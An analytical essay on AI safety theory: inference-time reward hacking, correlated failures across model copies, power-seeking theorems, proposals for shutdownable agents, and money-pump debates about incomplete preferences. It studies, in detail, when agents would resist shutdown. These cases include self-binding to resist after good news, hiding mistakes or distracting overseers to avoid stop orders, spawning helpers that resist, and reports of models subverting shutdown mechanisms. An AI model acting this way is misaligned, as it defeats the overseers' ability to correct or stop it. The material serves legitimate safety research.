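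One participant in an exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Developers can get something close to one without special training by sampling n answers from a language model and keeping the one that a scoring system rates highest. This method can return a given answer only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the model's probability of giving that answer in a single sample. Picking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as developers use methods like this to select more strongly for high scores, the true quality of the answers typically rises and then falls, because the scoring system is imperfect. The paper offers a way to find the best stopping point.

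### When many copies share a default

When many agents face the same decision, the risk of a disaster depends on whether they choose independently. Suppose a thousand companies each give an agent the same instruction, and each agent has a 1% chance of switching off the backups. If the agents choose independently, about ten companies lose their backups, and almost certainly fewer than 25. If instead every agent is a copy of one model, and training settled the choice once with the same odds, there is a 99% chance that no company loses its backups and a 1% chance that all thousand do. The expected number is ten either way, but it is practically impossible for all thousand companies to lose their backups if the agents choose independently.

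Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the general case. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's deviations from the response that would correct an error in the system, and ρ the average correlation between the deviations of two agents. The variance of the average deviation of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 stock-trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models also had more strongly correlated deviations.

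Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models open questions, such as naming a city. When pairs were rewarded for giving different answers, two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, more often than pairs of different models did, while two people agreed 4% of the time. The models gave different answers more often when told to write a long list and then choose from it at random, but telling a model to choose randomly is not a reliable substitute for a real random draw. A developer who wants independent choices could have ordinary software draw a random number for each agent.

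Shared defaults also make it harder for agents to check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents built on the same model can fail together on the same inputs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Asking nine more copies whether to switch off the backups would therefore add little protection.

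Correlation is not always harmful. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against assuming that using one algorithm everywhere is bad just because planting a single crop raises the risk of total failure. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that language-model traders kept prices closer to true value as their share of the market grew. But when all the traders received the same false commentary, the average pricing error grew with the models' share, reaching five to seven times the baseline. A shared default spreads good choices as well as bad ones, and developers who find a bad one can correct it in every copy.

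### Does training leave the choice to chance?

The examples so far treat a trained default as the result of a lottery. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) makes a similar assumption about the goals that agents learn. Its agent maximizes a learned reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the environment. Many reward functions would have produced the same behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent is equally likely to learn any of them.

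The video game CoinRun illustrates the problem. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's experience. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Their theorem concerns an agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training. It can shut down, or it can carry on and reach any of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. If a reward function makes shutting down the best choice, it must give shutdown a higher reward than each of the n states, because the agent could have collected those rewards repeatedly. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the n states produces a function that favours carrying on. This function fits the training data equally well, because neither state appeared in training. There are n such swaps for every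 function that favours shutdown. If all the functions are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% when n is nine.

The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent cares enough about later rewards. It applies to an agent that maximizes, but an agent that does not maximize is not automatically safe. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Krakovna and Kramar build on, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) find similar tendencies in decision procedures ranging from optimal to random.

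In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of equal likelihood. He asks what you would do if you came across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You could steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. You have probably never faced this choice, but having more options hardly lowers the chance that you will walk away, because you already know that stealing and cruelty are wrong. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have learned nothing about albino ones. Thorstad replies that current models learn to represent features such as theft and danger, and respond to those features in new situations. He accepts that they sometimes go wrong in unfamiliar cases, and that more training on shutdown requests and catastrophic risks could make them safer.

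Thorstad's reply convincingly counters the idea that every option that training leaves open is equally likely. It also weakens predictions based on counting the goals that training leaves open. But an agent that generalizes from features may still pick the wrong ones. The CoinRun agent responded to the end of the level rather than the coin. Its mistake was systematic, so its developers could have found it by moving the coin before they relied on the agent.

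The same goes for the cloud agent. If it learned in training to protect customers' data, it will probably leave the backups on, even in a system it has never seen, but if it was rewarded only for how much it saved, it will probably switch them off.

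## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

If training can leave an agent with a goal that nobody intended, people need to be able to switch it off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Benavoli and colleagues note that several leading language models sometimes subvert shutdown mechanisms, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) is among the newer evaluations of such behaviour. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to solve the shutdown problem by training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down.

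### Why an agent would interfere with its button

A theorem in *The Shutdown Problem* concerns an agent with three options. It can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case there is, say, a 50% chance that someone presses it. It can try to prevent this, which might lower the chance to 10%, or try to cause it, which might raise the chance to 90%. The agent's choice affects only these chances, not what would happen if the button were pressed or if it weren't.

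If the agent prefers what follows an unpressed button to what follows a pressed one, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it has the reverse preference, it will reliably try to cause the pressing. The proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
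- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- It does not mind how probability is divided among things it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

The conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption. An agent that would rather keep running prefers a 90% chance of doing so to a 50% chance. Most of the six assumptions are hard to give up in a useful agent, since an agent that could not think one step ahead would be little help, but the third is easier to question.

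Interfering usually takes time and energy, but this does not always deter an agent with complete preferences. Another theorem in the same paper shows that such an agent will sometimes accept a worse result now to influence the button later, as long as it is at all willing to give up something now for a larger gain later. A more patient agent will give up more.

### Why indifference is too fragile

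An agent with no preference about when it is shut down would have no reason to interfere just to change the timing. But a useful agent with complete preferences can hardly ever lack such a preference.

A *trajectory* is one complete course of an agent's operation, ending in shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* describes an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can be indifferent between the two trajectories in at most six of the 36 pairs.

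Suppose an agent that wants to collect facts is indifferent between three facts in a short trajectory and three in a long one. Then it must prefer four facts in a long trajectory to three in a short one, and may try to prevent shutdown to get them. It must also prefer four facts in a short trajectory to three in a long one, and may try to bring shutdown about. Indifference is therefore fragile, because one extra fact in either trajectory creates a preference.

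A missing preference is more robust to small improvements in one option. The person torn between accountancy and clowning was still torn after one salary rose slightly. Similarly, an agent could have no preference between getting three facts in a short trajectory and three in a long one, and still have none if the long trajectory offered four.

Under Thornley's condition, *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end at the same time, but none between trajectories that end at different times. This remains true however much better one of the trajectories becomes. All 36 pairs in the fact-finding example are gaps of this kind.

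Thornley defines a preference as a reliable choice, so training an agent to satisfy POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) means getting it to choose randomly between trajectories of different lengths. Researchers have done this with simple agents. The agent's other preferences matter much less for this purpose. Thornley's argument about shutdown is supposed to work even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips, which is the example he uses.

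### From POST to Neutrality

An agent that chooses randomly would be dangerous if it also chose randomly between resisting and allowing shutdown, because it would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that capable agents choose between prospects rather than guaranteed trajectories, and that the prospects they face always have the same possible shutdown times. For example, allowing shutdown might give a 99% chance of early shutdown and a 1% chance of late shutdown, while resisting reverses the odds.

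He thinks a competent agent would never rule out a shutdown time completely. If it did, and then updated its beliefs in the standard way, no later evidence could change its mind. It might bet everything it had against shutdown at that time, in return for nothing.

POST has to cover prospects as well as trajectories. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent would have preferences only between prospects with exactly the same possible shutdown times. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user has two options. The first gives $3 and an early shutdown for certain. The second gives a two-thirds chance of $2 with an early shutdown and a one-third chance of $5 with a late one. The first option is better in two of three equally likely states, and the agent has no preference between the results in the third. It would be natural for the agent to prefer the first option, but Thornley's condition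 rules this out, because the same reasoning leads to cyclic preferences.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

The agent compares each of six prospects, A to F, with the next, and F with A. In each comparison, it prefers the first prospect's outcome in two states and has no preference in the third. An agent that avoids cyclic preferences cannot prefer the first prospect overall in all six comparisons. Thornley assumes that having only some of these six preferences would be arbitrary, so the agent has none.

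The next step needs the principle that an agent should not give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your free flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. If the server offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would refuse, since you would be paying for something you don't care about. Similarly, an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown should refuse to give anything up to make either more likely.

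An agent satisfies *Neutrality* if it reliably chooses prospect X over prospect Y whenever the two have the same possible shutdown times and X is at least as good as Y given each of those times and better given at least one.

Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. So the agent nearly always has a way to allow shutdown that gives a better result at some shutdown time and no worse a result at any other. A neutral agent never resists when it has such an option.

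Reasoning of this form can go wrong. Suppose a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. But paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, so you should pay. Thornley replies that the reasoning fails here because you prefer an intact windscreen to a smashed one. A POST agent does not prefer late shutdown to early shutdown.

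### The rule that fills the gap

Neutrality leaves some ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes first, and investing is better if it doesn't. Neutrality permits either choice, even if the agent is 99% sure that it will still be running.

To make the agent useful, Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Let u_t(X) be the expected utility of prospect X given that shutdown comes at time t. For two prospects with the same finite set of possible shutdown times, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

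Σ u_t(X) > Σ u_t(Y),

where each sum runs over all those times. The probabilities of the shutdown times do not appear. Investing wins by 3 to 2, because its total is $0 + $3 and the alternative's is $1 + $1.

Adding these utilities makes sense only if they share a scale. Developers could fix the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two gambles, each with an even chance of early and late shutdown. One pays $1 only if shutdown is early, and the other pays $1 only if it is late. An extra dollar then counts equally whether shutdown is early or late. Developers could instead make a dollar with early shutdown count half as much as a dollar with late shutdown.

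The derivation also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility among prospects with a single, fixed shutdown time, that its preferences are transitive, and that it satisfies a weak form of independence. Suppose X has the larger sum. One can lower X's utilities slightly and then move utility from one shutdown time to another, which the agent doesn't mind, until the result is better than Y at every time. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers X to the lowered version and the rearranged version to Y. By transitivity, it prefers X to Y.

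In the following example, interfering with the button costs the agent one point but makes late shutdown more likely.

| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 (60% chance) | 9 (40% chance) | 6.0 | 13 |
| Interfere | 3 (30% chance) | 8 (70% chance) | 6.5 | 11 |

Suppose an agent can interfere with its shutdown button. If it leaves the button alone, it has a 60% chance of being shut down early with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of being shut down late with a score of 9. If it interferes, the chance of early shutdown falls to 30%, but the scores fall to 3 and 8. An agent that maximizes its expected score interferes, because 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5, while leaving the button alone gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0. An agent that follows Neutrality+ adds the scores without weighting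 them by probability, and leaves the button alone because 4 + 9 is more than 3 + 8. Neutrality would be enough in this case, since interfering loses a point whether shutdown comes early or late.

This agent leaves the shutdown button alone because a specific rule ranks that option above interfering, and the rule ignores the probabilities that make interfering attractive. Leaving the two options unranked would not be enough for safety, because both would then be permissible and an agent that chose randomly between them would sometimes interfere.

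Thornley acknowledges that an agent following Neutrality+ has complete preferences over all the options it will face once deployed. Its missing preferences matter during training, when it learns to disregard the timing of shutdown by choosing between trajectories of different lengths. The designers decide in advance how to fill the gap, rather than leaving it to trammelling, in which an agent's earlier choices narrow the options it treats as open. The proposal therefore shows that missing preferences can lead to a safer ranking, but not that an agent is safe when it is free to choose among its permitted options.

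### When a neutral agent may still resist

Suppose the agent in the example above believes that surviving after interference would show that it is unusually powerful and can therefore score 11 instead of 8. The sums are then 14 for interfering and 13 for leaving the button alone, so Neutrality+ requires the agent to interfere.

Thornley thinks such cases will be rare and mostly harmless. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news for the agent, because it would suggest that people approve of what it is doing. Surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In his illustration, that attempt raises the chance of late shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. Developers can also make resistance less attractive to the agent, for example by training in an aversion to it. Even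 a weak and patchy aversion would help, since the agent needs only some reason not to resist.

An agent could also block shutdown by accident. An agent that makes paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Building in several independent ways to shut the agent down would make this much less likely.

A more serious concern is that a neutral agent might create other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the easiest way for the agent to get more agents is to copy itself, and exact copies would also be neutral. To make capable agents that are not neutral, it would probably need a new training process, and it would then have its own problem of getting those agents to do what it wants. People could also watch for attempts to do this more easily than for every possible form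 of resistance.

This is a good reply for an agent that has to build its own helpers, but an agent with internet access could use an existing model that nobody trained to satisfy POST. Developers would have to restrict which helpers the agent can use or make sure those helpers also accept shutdown.

### Managing the news

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a subtler problem, in which an agent may arrange in advance to resist shutdown only if it receives good news. Thornley adapts one of their cases. An agent is sure to earn $2 and will observe a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will earn nothing more and shutdown will come late. If it lands tails, there is an 80% chance that shutdown will come early, but the agent will earn another $3 if shutdown comes late. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, reducing the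 chance of early shutdown to 20%.

| | Average earnings if shutdown is early | Average earnings if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

A neutral agent builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. The agent still doesn't care how likely late shutdown is, but the robot moves profitable cases into the group where shutdown comes late, which raises that group's average.

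Thornley points out that the agent has to bind itself before the toss. After the toss, resisting would again use resources without bringing any benefit the agent cares about. A price of $1 is enough to deter the agent from building the robot, but by the figures in the table, Neutrality+ would require it to build the robot at any price below about 42 cents.

When the agent can bind itself using few resources, Thornley expects it to do so openly, because hiding the attempt would use more. People could then notice and shut it down. If the method that used the fewest resources happened to be hidden, he expects the agent to commit to shutting itself down immediately after any news but the very best, which would raise its average at later shutdown times. This would be fairly benign, as he says, but the agent would not be much use to its owner.

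The argument that self-binding takes too many resources seems weakest for software agents. Building a robot takes materials and labour, but an agent that can schedule a program to run later may be able to bind itself with almost no resources. Developers would have to control that ability directly rather than rely on resource requirements to deter its use.

### An agent that ignores the risk of shutdown

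Neutrality also removes a reason for good behaviour. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. Either way, it will earn another $100 if it is not shut down early. The chance of early shutdown is 1% if it earns the money legally and 99% if it steals. Stealing yields a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so a neutral agent steals, even though it can expect to make about $3 by stealing and $100 by earning the money legally.

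Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Developers would have to get POST right the first time, but could then correct the agent's other preferences by trial and error. This helps if the harm is a theft that someone can repay, but not much if the agent's first mistake is irreversible. Thorstad adds that disregarding how long an agent operates greatly reduces its performance.

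### What if someone asks the agent to stop?

Thorstad also questions whether the original theorem shows that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He argues that the theorem describes only what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes picks up something foul on a walk. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once Thorstad asks the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to obey.

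A shutdown request could change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that continuing to run may lead to disaster, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster may come to prefer shutdown. The request also means that the agent would be defying someone if it interfered. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would not be indifferent to that, which contradicts the theorem's third assumption.

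*The Shutdown Problem* argues, in partial reply, that developers can try to train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button, but that interference is a complicated concept and nobody can yet check that such an aversion is strong and general enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad responds that developers would need this special training only if the agent were already willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which is a much stronger assumption than that it will not always do what people want.

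Thorstad is right that the theorem alone does not establish how likely such an agent is. But his argument helps least with the agents that worry Thornley most. When someone asks a paperclip maker to stop, it learns that people object to its plans, which gives it no reason to expect fewer paperclips if it carries on. Thorstad accepts that his reply would not work for agents that care little about human preferences, and says that those who fear such agents need to argue that they are likely. An agent could also disable its shutdown button before anyone had a reason to ask it to stop, when there would be no request for it to respect.

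### Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues make the agent's preference depend directly on a person's instruction, so that it prefers to shut down when told to shut down and to stay on when told to stay on. This resembles Thorstad's account of his dog, except that Benavoli and colleagues give obedience absolute priority over the task.

A large bonus for obedience would not be enough. If obeying is worth 100 points and evading shutdown lets an agent finish a task worth 60, the agent obeys. But if evading lets it finish two such tasks, it gains 120 points and evades. Any finite bonus fails if the agent can complete enough tasks. An infinite bonus would outweigh any difference in task scores, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its job from a bad one.

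The proposed solution gives each option two scores and compares them in order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. The first score is 1 for obeying the shutdown instruction and 0 for disobeying it. The second measures success at the task and matters only when the first scores are equal. An option that scores (1, 5) therefore beats one that scores (0, 1,000,000). This rule forbids evasion however much the agent could achieve by it, while Neutrality+ forbids evasion only when the calculation favors obeying.

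Benavoli and colleagues warn against relying on people's choices to teach an agent this ranking. If the training data do not record what the person had told the agent to do, the agent may learn that shutdown is always better or always worse, depending on which appears more often. They would build the first score into the agent and let it learn only the second, but they leave the implementation to future work.

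Absolute priorities also cause trouble when an agent is uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that gave "do not kill" absolute priority might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as an airline does when it keeps a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. Still, an agent slightly unsure whether a message was a shutdown command would have to give up any amount of success at its task to improve its chance of obeying.

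They also leave out choices over time, and note Thornley's point that an agent may accept a loss now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. An agent that always obeys shutdown instructions could still do better at its task by preventing anyone from giving one, for example by hiding a mistake or distracting the person in charge. Neutrality addresses this because an agent that ignores the probabilities of different shutdown times will not accept a loss to make an early shutdown instruction less likely.

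## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on training agents to lack certain preferences. An old objection from decision theory is that an agent that does not rank all its options can make a series of trades, called a *money pump*, that leaves it with a worse outcome than it could have had.

The best-known money pump targets cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant one at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original offer back and is $60 poorer, having paid each time for a post they preferred. An agent with incomplete preferences has no such reason to pay when it lacks a preference between two options, so the argument against it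 must be different.

### Overpaying and missing a saving

Suppose an AI agent books travel for its user. It prefers a hotel room for $200 to the same room for $210, but it doesn't rank the room at either price against a $200 apartment that is farther away and has a kitchen. In the usual notation, the $200 room is A, the $210 room is A-minus and the apartment is B. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness.

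In the *overpayment pump*, the agent starts with the $200 room. A broker offers to swap it for the apartment, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer the room. The broker then offers to swap the apartment for the same hotel room at $210. The agent may accept again, because it doesn't prefer the apartment. It now has the room it started with and has spent an extra $10.

In the *missed-saving pump*, the agent starts with the $210 room. It could swap this for the apartment and then the apartment for the $200 room. But it doesn't prefer the apartment to the room it has, so it may refuse the first swap. If it does, it keeps the $210 room when it could have had the same room for $200.

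Gustafsson would not count the second case as a money pump, because the agent only forgoes a gain. He imagines an endless series of offers, each worth more than the last, in which anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty. Stopping at any point means forgoing a sure gain, even for someone with sensible preferences. He concludes that forgoing a sure gain is not by itself a sign of irrationality. That is a fair point about rationality, but the traveller is $10 worse off in both hotel cases.

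### May end up worse, or must

Neither pump forces the agent to lose money. It could keep the apartment after the first swap, or accept both swaps in the second case, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls pumps like these *non-forcing* and thinks they are poor ways to exploit an agent, since the broker may end up with a hotel room in place of an apartment. In a *forcing* pump, the agent's preferences require the losing choice at every step. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either.

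If a broker made the two offers, an agent that tossed a fair coin whenever it had no preference would accept both, and so overpay, a quarter of the time. An agent that accepted every swap it didn't actively dislike would overpay every time. Neither agent's preferences would require these losses, but a designer should still worry about them.

If an agent's incomplete preferences permit a loss but don't require it, a designer can prevent the loss by changing the selection rule and leave the preferences incomplete. If the preferences required the loss, no selection rule could prevent it, and the designer would have to fill in the missing preferences. Non-forcing money pumps therefore show that the selection rule needs care, but it would take a forcing pump to show that incomplete preferences are untenable.

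### Gustafsson's forcing pump

Gustafsson builds a forcing pump by making the agent cautious about its own later choices. In the hotel example, the agent has the $200 room and knows that the broker will make up to four offers for it, in this order:

1. the same room for $210
2. the same room for $220
3. the apartment for $200
4. the apartment for $210

The offers stop as soon as the agent accepts one. If it refuses all four, it keeps the $200 room. It has no preference between the room and the apartment at any of these prices.

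Gustafsson's principle of caution tells an agent to avoid a course of action that might leave it worse off than the alternative and could not leave it better off. The agent should count every outcome that it could reach through permissible later choices. It works backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4, it may keep the $200 room or take the $210 apartment.
- At offer 3, refusing could leave it with the apartment for $210 instead of $200. Refusing could also leave it with the $200 room, but it doesn't prefer that to the $200 apartment. So it accepts.
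- At offer 2, it expects to get the $200 apartment if it refuses. It has no preference between that and the $220 room, so it may accept or refuse.
- At offer 1, refusing could leave it with the room for $220 instead of $210. Refusing could also leave it with the $200 apartment, but it doesn't prefer that to the $210 room. So it accepts.

The agent therefore pays $10 at the first offer for a room it could have kept by refusing every offer. If it still lacks those preferences after repeated small price changes, Gustafsson can extend the series of offers so that the agent pays a large sum at the start.

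An agent that considered only the current offer would refuse offer 1 because it prefers the $200 room. The pump works only on an agent that looks ahead and does not trust its later choices.

Gustafsson derives the principle of caution from the overpayment pump. He assumes that making both swaps is irrational, and that at least one of them must then be irrational by itself. The second isn't, because by then the $200 room is gone and the agent doesn't prefer the apartment to the $210 room. So the first swap is irrational, and since that cannot depend on what the agent does later, it is a mistake even if the agent keeps the apartment. A cautious agent therefore refuses the first swap and avoids overpaying, but the same caution makes it pay in the series of four offers.

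The full argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent knows all the offers in advance, and reasons backwards from the last one.
- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free.
- Only the options still open matter to a choice. Gustafsson calls this *decision-tree separability*.
- If a missing preference survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
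- Preferences are irrational if they would force an irrational choice in any possible situation, however unlikely.

A designer has little reason to accept the last assumption, since a loss that almost never happens may be worth tolerating to get an agent that people can switch off. But the argument depends most on separability. If the agent may take its earlier refusals into account, the second swap in the overpayment pump can be the mistake, and Gustafsson's case for caution fails.

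An agent that knows it would keep the $200 room at offer 4 seems to have no reason to protect itself against a choice it won't make. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes assumptions only about what the agent would be permitted to do, not about what it expects to do. His reply may be right about rationality, but it is a strange basis for designing an agent. A designer who knows the selection rule can tell the agent what it will do later, and the agent can then keep its $10.

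### Policies that avoid the pumps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. In the overpayment pump, an agent that gave up the $200 room for the apartment may not then take the room for $210, so it keeps the apartment.

Another policy is to trade only for something strictly preferred. The agent then keeps the $200 room in the overpayment pump, because it doesn't prefer the apartment. If its preferences are transitive, no series of such trades can leave it with something worse than it started with. But in the missed-saving pump, the agent refuses the apartment and so always misses the saving.

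A third policy is to compare complete plans before the first choice, reject any plan whose result is worse than another's, and avoid the rejected plans from then on. The table shows the possible outcomes of each policy. In the first three rows, the agent considers one offer at a time.

| Policy | Overpayment pump | Missed-saving pump |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse any swap between unranked options | $200 room, $210 room or apartment | $200 room, $210 room or apartment |
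| Never choose anything ranked below an option already turned down | $200 room or apartment | $200 room, $210 room or apartment |
| Trade only for something strictly preferred | $200 room | $210 room |
| Compare complete plans | $200 room or apartment | $200 room or apartment |

Thornley's policy relies on memory, which does not help in the missed-saving pump because the agent makes its first choice before anyone offers it the $200 room. The agent also has to look ahead. Thornley assumes that it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own choices, so it can see that the apartment leads to the $200 room and cannot lead to anything worse than the room it has.

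His policy also defeats Gustafsson's series of four offers. After refusing the apartment for $200, the agent cannot take it for $210, so refusing offer 3 is no longer risky. After refusing the room for $210, the agent cannot take the room for $220. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to the $200 room or the $200 apartment, so the agent has no reason to pay.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, following the policy never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose the agent turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. Choosing Z would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down X for two worse options.

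Gustafsson concedes that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires agents to stick to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. But he doubts that rationality requires this. At offer 4, an agent that planned to keep its $200 room doesn't prefer the room to the $210 apartment. Its original reason not to plan on the $210 apartment was that it could have had the apartment for $200. That opportunity is now gone, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in changing course.

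Thornley answers that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the debate about AI is about what advanced agents will do. An agent that follows such a policy avoids the losses whether or not rationality requires the policy. I think this is enough to defeat the money-pump argument as a prediction about AI, if developers can train the policy reliably.

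### Do coherence theorems exist?

Many writers on AI safety have appealed to *coherence theorems*, which are supposed to show that an agent will be liable to choose dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These writers argue that advanced agents will maximize expected utility, since they would presumably avoid dominated strategies.

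*There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives expected utility maximization from completeness and other conditions on preferences, and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't either. Dutch book arguments, which show that people with inconsistent degrees of belief will accept bets that are sure to lose money, concern beliefs rather than preferences.

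The *complete class theorem* comes closest. It concerns policies, which specify what an agent does in response to each possible observation. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances.

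With two circumstances, rain and sun, each policy can be plotted as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in sun on the other. If no policy beats the agent's own, and the agent can mix policies at random, one can draw a straight line through the agent's point with every other available policy on or below the line. The slope of the line gives the probabilities of rain and sun for which the agent's policy is best.

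But the graph requires a single utility number for each outcome, which an agent with incomplete preferences does not have. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and cannot prove it.

One defender replied that money pumps could supply the missing step by establishing completeness, and that the rest of the argument would then follow from the complete class theorem. In this reply, an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to swapping them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction the pump requires. However, this assumes that an agent with no preference accepts any swap, which is only one possible selection rule. The agents in the last three rows of the table refuse at least some of these swaps.

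The same defender compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which avoids dominated strategies only because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that one can describe a rock as indifferent between all options, so it is not an example of incomplete preferences. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to A-minus but does not rank B against either. This example shows that power and incomplete preferences are logically compatible, but not that anyone could build such an agent or that it would compete well with others.

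Other critics thought Thornley was making too much of an omission. They said that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries often leave some out. Another reply to the post was that coherence arguments "still apply quite strongly" once the model includes trade over time. Thornley accepts that there are coherence theorems if the term covers any result relevant to coherence. But he points out that the original argument was supposed to establish completeness, so leaving it out of the stated assumptions is a serious mistake.

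Thornley is right about this, and his critics largely agree about what the theorems show. He also accepts that agents trained in standard ways might still maximize expected utility for other reasons.

Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs and for continuity also rely on completeness. Without it, he can still argue against cyclic preferences, including cycles in which the agent is indifferent at some steps and has a strict preference at others.

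### Petersen's theorems

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes only that preferences contain no such cycle, a condition known as Suzumura consistency. Petersen starts from strong maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) proposed for such agents in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that it ranks below another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no such option remains.

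For example, suppose the booking agent is indifferent between the $210 room and a hostel bed, but does not rank the hostel bed against the $200 room. An ordinary maximality rule permits the hostel bed, because the agent prefers no other option to it. Bradley's rule forbids it, because it is only as good as the $210 room, which the agent would not choose. Bradley proves that his rule always permits at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent.

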